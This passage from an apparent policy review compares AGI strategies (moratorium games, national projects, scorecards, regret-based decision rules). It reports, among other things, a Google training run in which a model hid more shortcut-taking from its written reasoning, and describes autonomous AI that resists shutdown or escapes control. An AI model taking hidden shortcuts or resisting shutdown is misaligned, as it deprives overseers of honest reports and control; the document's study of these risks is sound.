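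Barnett and Scher also point out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see what was happening and intervene. That balance would be hard to maintain without cooperation. If states maintained it by opening their projects to each other's inspectors, they would have built much of an off switch, and a treaty could then specify which activities would provoke a response.

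### When restraint serves a state's own interest

Both the treaty and the threat are meant to restrain states that would otherwise race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a simple game to ask when a state would want to pause out of self-interest.

Two states each choose to race or pause. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, which harms both states equally. If the winner has paused, there is no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1. When the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0, and loss of control costs both states *C*. The value of the game to one state is then

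P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] − P(lose) × (1 − r)C,

where *s* is the state's own safety level and *r* is its rival's. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Evenly matched states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82% when technological uncertainty (σ) is 0.1 and 68% when σ is 0.2. The table applies the formula to these states with *C* set to 1, which puts loss of control as far below defeat in value as victory is above it. Each cell gives the value to the state choosing the row.

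| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 if σ is 0.1; 0.22 if σ is 0.2 |
| Race | 0.57 if σ is 0.1; 0.48 if σ is 0.2 | 0.28 |

When uncertainty is low, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would need penalties as well as inspections, because a state would want to race even if it knew its rival had paused. When uncertainty is higher, a state gains less by racing, so its best choice is to do whatever the other does. Inspections could then be enough, because each state wants to pause as long as it can trust the other to pause too.

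States also become more willing to pause as loss of control becomes more costly or victory less valuable. For evenly matched states, the model gives these thresholds:

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| σ is 0.1, winner takes everything | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| σ is 0.2, winner takes everything | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| σ is 0.1, a safe loser still gets 0.3 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

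A leader who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as victory is good should therefore pause in all three situations, even if no one else does. But a leader who thinks defeat by a rival is almost as bad as extinction would set *C* close to zero and race.

A large lead makes agreement harder in one respect. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader would pause whatever the follower did once *C* was above about 1, but the follower would join only if *C* was above 3.7. Between these values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. An agreement might then have to offer the follower a share of the benefits so that it had less to gain by racing.

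The model supports a long moratorium less than it first appears to. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula somebody always builds it, so σ actually measures how much luck affects who wins. Even when both states pause, one of them soon wins safely. The model therefore fits states that take full precautions while building superintelligence better than states that give it up for decades. The states also play the game only once, so neither can respond if it catches the other cheating.

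Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They point to expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries set up after a summit in Britain in 2023. But creating an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a race. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. A separate model from RAND suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development.

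### Riding out the transition

RAND analysts have also considered how states could avoid disaster without agreeing to stop. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. The conflict gets worse when Root adds powerful new weapons, the option of striking first, or repeated play, even though repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating. The prospects improve only when the game includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misaligned AI or the spread of AI to terrorists. Like the moratorium game, this suggests that a shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile, but Root expects the danger to support limits on the spread of AI, not necessarily a halt.

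*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the outcome of the race less decisive, rather than trying to win or slow it. The United States would protect its AI industry from disruption and develop defences against new military uses of AI, so that a rival who reached AGI first would gain less by attacking. Reducing the winner's advantage would also make a pause easier to accept in the moratorium game, although that isn't the strategy's purpose.

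Mazarr proposes closer cooperation. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and might work together against shared dangers such as biological terrorism. Each would continue to develop AI, gather intelligence about the other's progress and prepare society for attacks and accidents. Mazarr compares this to the nuclear peace of the Cold War, which in his view rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate. Constant threats to strike first would undermine that kind of peace.

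His proposal depends on takeoff speed. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country can dominate the rest. If AI research suddenly became much faster, a small lead could turn into a large one before promises and defences had time to work. He accepts that leaders might also act rashly if they merely believed this was about to happen.

Resilience can also conflict with the ability to halt AI development. Mazarr wants countries to hide and disperse parts of their AI infrastructure, whereas a halt requires them to gather chips in places that inspectors can watch. Hidden and hardened data centres would be harder for a rival to attack, but harder to shut down if an AI escaped control. A government that fears war more than misalignment should find this tradeoff acceptable, but one that wants to keep the option of a halt should look for other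 kinds of resilience, such as secure power grids and better medical defences, which don't make chips harder to find.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

International support for restraint grew in November 2026, but no government committed to a halt. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could help governments monitor AI, but Guterres cannot impose one.

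Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, which would have to lead a halt, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, two of the companies that a halt would have to stop.

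Campaigners are also trying to stop development through the courts. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further work on the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair business practices laws and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A victory would restrain American companies but not Chinese ones. By Scher and colleagues' 2025 estimate, that would give the United States about six months to persuade China to stop too.

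## Scoring several options at once

A real policy, such as an American national project, settles several choices at once. Two groups of researchers have rated whole policies side by side. Both based their ratings on their own judgement, without a formal model or survey.

### Three strategies on one map

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Convergence Analysis, compares three strategies. Under cooperative development, several developers keep building AI under national regulation and international agreements. Careful developers use their lead to spread protective technologies, such as defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, before dangerous AI becomes widely available. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a coalition of allies takes control of its AI companies, races to build aligned AI and uses it to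 stop others from building dangerous AI. Under a global moratorium, governments halt the development of AI above some level of ability until researchers know how to continue safely.

The best strategy depends mainly on alignment difficulty and timelines. Martin and colleagues grade alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, methods already in use in 2024, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also work for AGI. Levels 4 to 7 require methods that are still experimental, such as reading a model's internal states. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. Timelines are the number of years until AI could fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task, a capability close to AGI. The table condenses their map, following their explanations of it.

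| Alignment | AGI about 3 years away or less | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Possibly a moratorium | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Possibly a moratorium | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Hard or impossible | Moratorium | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

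If AGI is decades away, ordinary regulation has time to work and researchers may find new ways to align AI. If it is only a few years away, rivals are more tempted to race. Attackers also gain an advantage, because one group can attack as soon as the technology exists, while a whole society has to adopt the defence. A central project could then keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, provided it could align its own. If nobody can align AI, it doesn't matter who wins, and Martin and colleagues call the contest a "suicide race". If AGI is very close, they consider a moratorium even if alignment is easy, because the world would have no time to prepare for misuse or conflict.

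They also rank the strategies by how easily advocates could persuade governments to adopt them. Cooperative development comes first because it extends existing policies, strategic advantage second because arms races have precedents, and a moratorium last. For the map, though, they assume all three are feasible and that China might negotiate in good faith. They also assume the reader starts roughly indifferent between the strategies, which they admit is unrealistic. The map therefore shows how each circumstance should shift an opinion. Someone who expects strategic advantage to end in a world war should object to it less if alignment is easy and AGI is close, but may still object.

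The conclusion for hard alignment and long timelines is doubtful. If alignment is impossible, fifty years of research won't help. In that case, cooperative development makes sense only for the early decades, with a moratorium ready for later.

A strategy can also change the timelines used to justify it. Suppose alignment is easy and AGI is eight years away, so cooperative development is best. If a government races anyway and cuts the wait to four years, racing then looks like the right choice. Martin and colleagues warn that adopting strategic advantage too early would speed up AI and worsen the rivalry without securing a lead.

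### Four scenarios and four dangers

Barnett and Scher compare policies under the same circumstances. They assume that alignment is hard and that dangerous AI will arrive within years or decades, then rate four scenarios on their four dangers.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
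| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings mostly follow from the scenario descriptions. Racing leaves less time for alignment research. The spread of powerful models raises the risk of losing control as well as the risk of misuse, since more people can do frontier research and a pause is harder to arrange. A national project limits the spread but starts an arms race. A halt still rates "mid" for the risk of a lasting bad order, presumably because governments could abuse the powers it requires.

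Threats of sabotage would slow AI development but could lead to war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count mutual deterrence as racing, because it slows both sides. But they find it unclear whether states should pursue it, partly because of the danger of military escalation.

No other scenario does better than the halt on any of the four dangers. Someone who accepts the ratings can therefore prefer the halt without deciding whether a war is worse than a dictatorship. They can also prefer sabotage to a national project without weighing the dangers against each other. Choosing between Light-Touch and a national project does require weighing them, because each does better on some dangers.

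A critic of the halt therefore has to dispute the ratings or point to something they omit. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits and difficulty of implementation as disadvantages but don't rate them. Their ratings also assume the halt is in place, but a government can only choose to attempt one. Martin and colleagues warn that a failed moratorium could be much worse than none, because it might slow the most careful developers most and make them lose the lead they needed to build defences.

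Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default path carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, a halt that holds carries 10%, and a halt that collapses carries 50%. Attempting a halt then reduces the risk only if it has more than a 25% chance of holding. If a collapse carries a 60% risk instead, the halt needs more than a 40% chance of holding.

### Where the scorecards agree and conflict

Martin and colleagues' strategic advantage option closely resembles Barnett and Scher's US National Project, and their moratorium resembles the halt. Both groups consider a national race very dangerous and a worldwide halt the safest course, though hard to bring about. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be, because Barnett and Scher list Martin and colleagues' analysis among the earlier works most similar to their own.

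The two groups disagree about letting several companies continue. Martin and colleagues would make cooperative development the default wherever it can work, because it has the fewest risks of its own and leaves the other strategies open. Barnett and Scher call Light-Touch extremely unsafe. Compared with Light-Touch, cooperative development adds stronger rules, international agreements and a deliberate effort to build defences, so the two groups disagree less than it seems. But cooperative development also depends on those defences, and Barnett and Scher doubt that defences can keep up with attacks.

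Most of the remaining conflict comes from their different assumptions. Martin and colleagues also favour a moratorium if alignment is hard and AGI is less than 20 years away. They differ more over when to prepare for one. Martin and colleagues think that if AGI is decades away, preparing immediately could use up political support too soon, whereas Barnett and Scher want governments to build the off switch now.

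They also differ over whether centralising would help with alignment. Martin and colleagues think a central project could handle a moderately difficult alignment problem better than regulated companies could, because it could do as much alignment research as it wanted. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high with or without a national project. The advantage that Martin and colleagues describe would disappear if the race left the project no time for the research, and they accept that the pressure to cut safety work would be strong.

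Broad categories can hide important differences. MacAskill's consortium would fall under strategic advantage, although he designed it partly to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence. Neither scorecard includes Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy, which is meant to keep leaders' long-term options open however AI develops.

### What a comparison has to cover

Barnett and Scher rate only dangers, and Martin and colleagues map only two circumstances. Neither scorecard shows everything involved in choosing what to build, who builds it and when.

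| Consideration | What to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Can anyone bring the option about in time? | Whole brain emulation is very unlikely to arrive before AGI built by machine learning |
| Effect on each danger | Which dangers grow and which shrink? | Merging companies leaves fewer projects to protect from thieves but concentrates power |
| Size and spread of benefits | How much do people gain, how soon, and who are they? | A launch that lengthens only billionaires' lives justifies almost no risk to everyone else |
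| Rivals' reactions | Would others speed up, join in or attack? | China might merge its projects if the United States merged its own |
| Quality of execution | How much better is a good version than a bad one? | Depending on details, a consortium's voting rules could restrain the United States or let it decide alone |
| Reversibility | Can people undo the choice if it goes badly? | Governments can lift a ban, but nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a dangerous model is gone |
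| Where the option leads next | What does it make easier or harder later? | A good adviser is easy to turn into an agent |

Quality of execution is particularly hard to rate, because the same option can be carried out in very different ways. Martin and colleagues observe that wartime pressure could override safety in the Manhattan Project, while supporters of a national project point to NASA as a government programme that took safety seriously. Regulation varies as much, since good rules could enforce careful testing, while bad ones might burden law-abiding companies and do nothing about the worst risks.

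Martin and colleagues pay most attention to reversibility. Governments can move from cooperative development to a moratorium by gradually tightening the rules. Strategic advantage is much harder to abandon, since arms races are difficult to calm and rivals have little reason to trust a government that has just tried to beat them. A national project that followed the stopping rules Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would be easier to leave than one without them. Governments could also move from a moratorium to cooperative development, although improved chips might then cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Martin and colleagues think switching from a moratorium to strategic advantage is infeasible.

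Barnett and Scher also sketch how their scenarios could lead into one another, but they assume that the world avoids catastrophe at every step. Risk accumulates across stages, so a scenario that looks tolerable by itself can be a bad place to start if it leads to another dangerous one. For example, if a path has three stages, each with an independent 10% risk of catastrophe (an invented figure), the total risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

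### Five problems that pull against each other

A policy can also look good because its drawback is in a category that nobody checked. *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, offers a list for evaluating how a defence strategy deals with AGI. The list comes from a paper Mitre wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. Mitre doesn't rate policies, but the last column of the table applies his list to one example, a government effort to make American AGI arrive sooner.

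| Problem | What could happen | Likely effect of speeding up American AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One country suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves its victim unable to strike back in kind | A rival is less likely to get one first |
| Systemic shifts | AI changes what makes countries powerful, and those that adopt it well gain influence | Helps only if the armed forces and the economy also learn to use it |
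| Empowered nonexperts | AI guides untrained people through making dangerous weapons or malicious software | Depends on who gets access |
| Artificial entities | An autonomous AI acts against its developers' intentions and may resist shutdown | Worse, because there is less time for safety research |
| Instability | Fear of a rival's AGI leads to an arms race or a pre-emptive attack, even if the fear is mistaken | Worse, because rivals feel more threatened |

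Mitre has stressed that progress on one problem could unintentionally make another worse, according to NSI's summary of the same title (2025). For example, speeding up AGI development reduces the danger of a rival's wonder weapon but adds to instability. Similarly, if a government lets companies and soldiers use powerful models widely, the country adapts faster, but more untrained people can misuse them. Tightly restricting access reduces misuse, but the country may fall behind others that use AI.

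Military history also gives some reason to doubt that arriving first matters most. Mitre cites research suggesting that adopting a new technology well has mattered more than making the breakthrough. If AGI follows that pattern, a lead of a few months is worth much less than supporters of strategic advantage believe. But the pattern won't hold if AGI produces a decisive weapon at once.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that two interdependent conditions must be met before humanity can enjoy AI's benefits. People must be able to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and relations between rival powers must be stable enough for anyone to build such a world. If this argument is right, adding separate scores for the two conditions would be misleading, because success at one can't make up for failure at the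 other.

### What changes the verdict

The assumed alternative matters as much for a national project as for an international one. If the government would otherwise improvise a national project during a crisis, planning one in advance, with stopping rules and outside oversight, could be safer. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project, but they don't expect Light-Touch to last, so they have reason to study how to make one less dangerous.

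Changing the assumed alignment difficulty has a similar effect. If AGI is four years away, Martin and colleagues favour racing if alignment is easy and a worldwide ban if it is hard. Barnett and Scher list alignment difficulty among the assumptions that would change their predictions and plans if substantially wrong. The others include the political and technical feasibility of a halt, the weakness of defences, and the belief that misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction whoever built it.

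Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants' recommendations in RAND's crisis exercises depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. A vague definition could therefore push a government into a hasty decision.

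People can also agree on every rating but prefer different options because their values differ. Someone most worried about bioterrorism may prefer a national project to Light-Touch, while someone most worried about dictatorship may prefer Light-Touch. Martin and colleagues most want to avoid extinction and futures with more suffering than flourishing. Next is a lasting authoritarian order in which most lives are still worth living, and then the permanent adoption of even good values, since it would prevent further moral progress. A reader who thinks permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction should judge strategic advantage more harshly than they do.

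### How forecasts divide the camps

Much of the disagreement comes from different predictions about AI rather than different values. Amadori and colleagues sort experts into three doctrines according to what they expect AI to do. Adherents of the dominance and extinction doctrines expect superintelligence soon, and expect it to be overwhelmingly powerful. The dominance camp thinks its builders will be able to control it, while the extinction camp thinks they won't learn how in time. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of people's work without overturning the economy or the world order, and most of them also expect slower progress.

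These forecasts correspond roughly to different parts of Martin and colleagues' map. If AGI will come soon and be controllable, that suggests pursuing strategic advantage. If it will come soon and be uncontrollable, that suggests a moratorium, and if it will come slowly, cooperative development. Two people who care equally about their children's survival could therefore support opposite policies. Dan Hendrycks, who now advocates deterrence, raised his estimate of the risk of extinction from uncontrolled superintelligence from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023, presumably more because his forecast had changed than because his values had.

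The sorting can't prove that forecasts matter more than values, because Amadori and colleagues used forecasts to define the groups. Some views also don't fit the groups neatly. Essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fit the replacement doctrine, though both men expect rapid progress, and Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe, including intentional misuse, at 10% to 25%. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan that includes a 20-year moratorium, so the classification doesn't come from a neutral party. Still, in Bostrom's timing models a value judgement alone moved the best launch date by 30 years, so a comparison of paths needs both forecasts and values.

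A government also has to consider what its rivals believe. A country that holds the replacement doctrine will see the extreme measures that the dominance doctrine encourages as unprovoked aggression against an ordinary industry. Amadori and colleagues warn that this difference in beliefs could lead to conflict. A policy may therefore be dangerous when governments' forecasts differ, even if it would be safe otherwise.

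### Where late 2026 falls on the map

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that, on mostly software tasks, this length doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and they are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

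Going from 27 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours would take a little over six doublings. That is under two years at METR's current rate, or a little over three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time that Amadori and colleagues cite from METR's earlier work. Either figure suggests short timelines, if the trend continues and success on long software tasks carries over to other work.

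Succeeding half the time on software tasks is still far short of being able to replace any remote worker. Experts in a discussion published by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted a persistent gap between the usual measures of AI progress and the abilities that matter most for national security. They also held that the risks grow with AI's reasoning and autonomy rather than depending on a single milestone, so time could be short even if nobody agrees on when AGI will arrive.

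The evidence on alignment difficulty is more mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the test differed greatly from the training. Training on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

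*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a different problem. During one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The training made misbehaviour harder to see, and the results don't show that there was less of it.

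These results make it hard to believe that alignment is easy in Martin and colleagues' sense. They are consistent with moderate difficulty, since some newer methods do carry over, but also with those methods working on today's models and failing on much more capable ones. If AGI is less than five years away, a moratorium is the better choice if alignment is hard, but the choice between a moratorium and strategic advantage remains open if alignment is moderately difficult. If AGI is three years away or less, the case for a moratorium is stronger at any difficulty.

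Martin and colleagues do not favour cooperative development in any of those cases, though they consider it the easiest strategy to adopt. It is also the strategy that the White House accord and the Paris Call most resemble. The map is drawn for someone with no initial preference, so someone who started out strongly in favour of cooperation could still prefer it. But they would need a reason to expect these voluntary promises to become binding rules within a few years.

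It is also unclear whether a moratorium is feasible. Martin and colleagues assumed that it was, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to one. If a halt would probably collapse, racing would still be dangerous if alignment is hard, so governments would have to look for ways to slow down that didn't depend on a worldwide agreement. If China would keep to a halt, the main obstacle might be the reluctance of both governments, and rating a halt as infeasible on a scorecard for that reason would help to keep it infeasible.

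## Expected value, worst cases and regret

Governments may have to choose a path before anyone knows how hard alignment is or whether a worldwide halt would hold. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under such uncertainty, and people who agree on the facts can reach different decisions if they use different rules.

The table below scores three options out of 100, taking benefits and dangers together. All the numbers are invented.

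| Option | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderate | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 90 | 50 | 5 |
| One national project | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| Slow development with the capacity to halt | 65 | 58 | 45 |

The 45 in the last row is based on the assumptions that governments would stop AI development if alignment turned out to be hard, and that the halt would last.

Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. This rule doesn't eliminate any of the three options here, because each is best in one column. Such conflicts are normal, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a remark that cases where one rule is best whatever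 the facts turn out to be are "rare and uninteresting".

### Averaging over the possibilities

The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its scores weighted by their probabilities. An optimist might think alignment has a 60% chance of being easy, a 30% chance of being moderate and a 10% chance of being hard. For the optimist, continuing as now has an expected value of

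0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 5 = 69.5.

A pessimist might put the same three probabilities at 20%, 30% and 50%.

| Option | Optimist's expected value | Pessimist's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 69.5 | 35.5 |
| One national project | 67 | 39 |
| Slow development with the capacity to halt | 60.9 | 52.9 |

So the optimist should continue and the pessimist should slow down, although they agree on every score in the original table.

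If the chance of moderate alignment stays at 30% and *h* is the chance that alignment is hard, continuing has an expected value of 78 − 85*h* and slow development has one of 62.9 − 20*h*. Slow development is therefore better when *h* is above about 23%. The national project is never the best option on these assumptions.

People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is well above or well below 23%. Experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary so widely that even this much agreement is unlikely.

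### Choosing without probabilities

Deep uncertainty means that people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities, models or values needed for a decision. Some decision rules for these situations don't use probabilities.

One of them, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible score is highest. The worst scores in the table are 5, 10 and 45, so slow development wins easily.

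The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a similar "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for regulators facing catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the worst case for AI is bad enough for this principle to justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of the danger. This argument supports taking action, but it doesn't settle whether that action should be stricter rules for companies or a worldwide halt.

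Another rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given situation is the difference between its score and the score of the best option in that situation. If alignment is easy, slow development scores 65 and the best option, continuing, scores 90, so slow development has a regret of 25.

| Regret | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderate | Alignment is hard | Largest regret |
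|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| One national project | 10 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Slow development with the capacity to halt | 25 | 2 | 0 | 25 |

Slow development also has the smallest maximum regret. It gives up a lot if alignment is easy, but the other options give up more if alignment is hard. People sometimes confuse minimizing the largest regret with choosing the option with the best worst case, but the two rules lead to the same choice only in special cases.

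### What happens if the halt fails

Suppose everyone knows that a halt would collapse. If alignment is hard, slow development scores 5 instead of 45, and the national project has the best score, 10. The largest regrets become 10 for continuing, 10 for the national project and 25 for slow development, which drops from first place to last. The national project now beats slow development in every column, so slow development is dominated and no sensible rule could select it.

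Continuing as now is as dangerous as before, but its largest regret has fallen from 40 to 10. Regret measures how much more the best choice would have gained, so it is low when every choice leads to disaster.

Cautious rules therefore depend on feasibility as much as expected value does. Someone who recommends a halt because the worst case is so bad has to show that a halt would prevent it.

Governments don't know whether a halt would hold. We can represent this by splitting hard alignment into two situations, one in which the halt holds and one in which it collapses. The two cautious rules then lead to different choices. Slow development still has the smallest maximum regret, at 25, because a failed halt scores only 5 points less than the best alternative. But slow development's worst score is now 5, compared with 10 for the national project, so the worst-case rule selects the national project.

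To use expected value, we also need the probability that the halt holds. With the pessimist's other probabilities, slow development is the best choice if that probability is above about 31%.

### Searching for the ways a plan could fail

Real policy choices involve far more than four possible situations. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, uses computers to explore many of them to find a robust option, one that does acceptably well across many plausible situations, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

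*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, rather than predicting the future and then looking for the plan that suits it.

Analysts first work with decision-makers to set out the goals, options and uncertainties. Then they run a model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time, and look for conditions shared by the cases in which a proposed plan fails. Finally, the analysts and decision-makers consider how to revise the plan and whether the revisions are worthwhile. They repeat the process until they settle on a plan.

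RAND used this method in 2007 to test a water plan for a fast-growing part of Southern California. The local agency had planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and recycled water by 600%, but hadn't considered climate change. RAND simulated 200 futures and counted the plan as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the futures.

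Most of the failures occurred when rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into underground aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The plan generally worked unless all three happened together. The agency responded by expanding recycling and the storage of surplus water, and by planning to check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand. The revised plan failed in only 25 of the 200 futures. Even local people who doubted climate change supported it, so their support didn't depend on agreeing about the forecast.

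We can do a small version of this search with the invented table. If a score below 40 counts as failure, continuing and the national project both fail whenever alignment is hard. Slow development fails only if alignment is hard and the halt collapses. The obvious revision is to make a collapse less likely, for example by tracking chips before anyone needs to shut them down.

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert argues that expert advice based on predictions can undermine trust when the experts are sure to be surprised. Advice about AGI is especially vulnerable to this because even the definition of AGI is in dispute.

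### A result from climate policy

Climate economists also have to choose between models without knowing which is right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) builds 100 models of the world by combining published models of economic and population growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. It works out the best policy for each model, then tests every policy in all 100 models.

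The policy with the smallest maximum regret reached zero net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, earlier than about 80% of the others. Under this policy, expected peak warming averaged 2.2°C and did not exceed 2.6°C in any of the worlds. Across all the policies, it went as high as 5°C.

Cutting emissions quickly did well because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regret from emitting too much was about 15 times the largest from emitting too little. The worst outcomes came mostly from models in which warming does lasting harm to economic growth.

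Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy with the highest expected value if all the models are equally likely. It reached zero emissions nearly thirty years later. They attribute the difference to taking regret into account, but regret can't fully explain it. Their policy with the lowest average regret also reached zero in 2050. If every situation has the same weight, the option with the lowest average regret is always the one with the highest average score, because the best achievable score in each situation doesn't depend on which option we are judging. So part of the gap must come from how the calculations measure outcomes or which policies they compare.

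That some mistakes are worse than others matters for AGI too. If building it too early could kill everyone while building it too late would only postpone its benefits, a regret rule will tend to favour delay. But the climate study tests fixed emissions paths and assumes the world follows them. It leaves out whether governments would keep their promises, which decided the result in the invented table, and what people might learn along the way.

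### First attempts with AI

An early application to AI dealt with driverless cars. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares 500 scenarios for introducing the cars. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, allowing them on the road once they are slightly better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

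This is a close precedent for the choice between building AGI soon and waiting, and it favours going early. But part of the gain comes from the cars improving faster once they are in use. A manufacturer can fix its other cars after a faulty one kills a few people, but a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody alive to fix it.

In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) applied robust decision making to automation, using thousands of simulated futures to look for policies that would support growth without greatly increasing inequality. According to a summary by RAND, the results favour strong incentives for AI that improves already automated processes and moderate limits on AI that replaces workers.

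*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a future with AI assistants to one with autonomous agents. On average, giving up agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk.

Giving up agents may be worth that price if they could cause human extinction. If we valued avoiding extinction at 50 times annual GDP (an invented figure), giving up agents would need to reduce the chance of extinction by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points to be worthwhile.

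Other researchers have proposed using the method for AI safety but have not yet run simulations. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect what happens if prevention fails. He proposes a registry in which companies, cloud providers and governments would state in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. Analysts could then look for missing or conflicting responses.

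Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When the players didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. This suggests that cooperation on a halt would be difficult, since nobody knows how capable AI has to be before it becomes dangerous.

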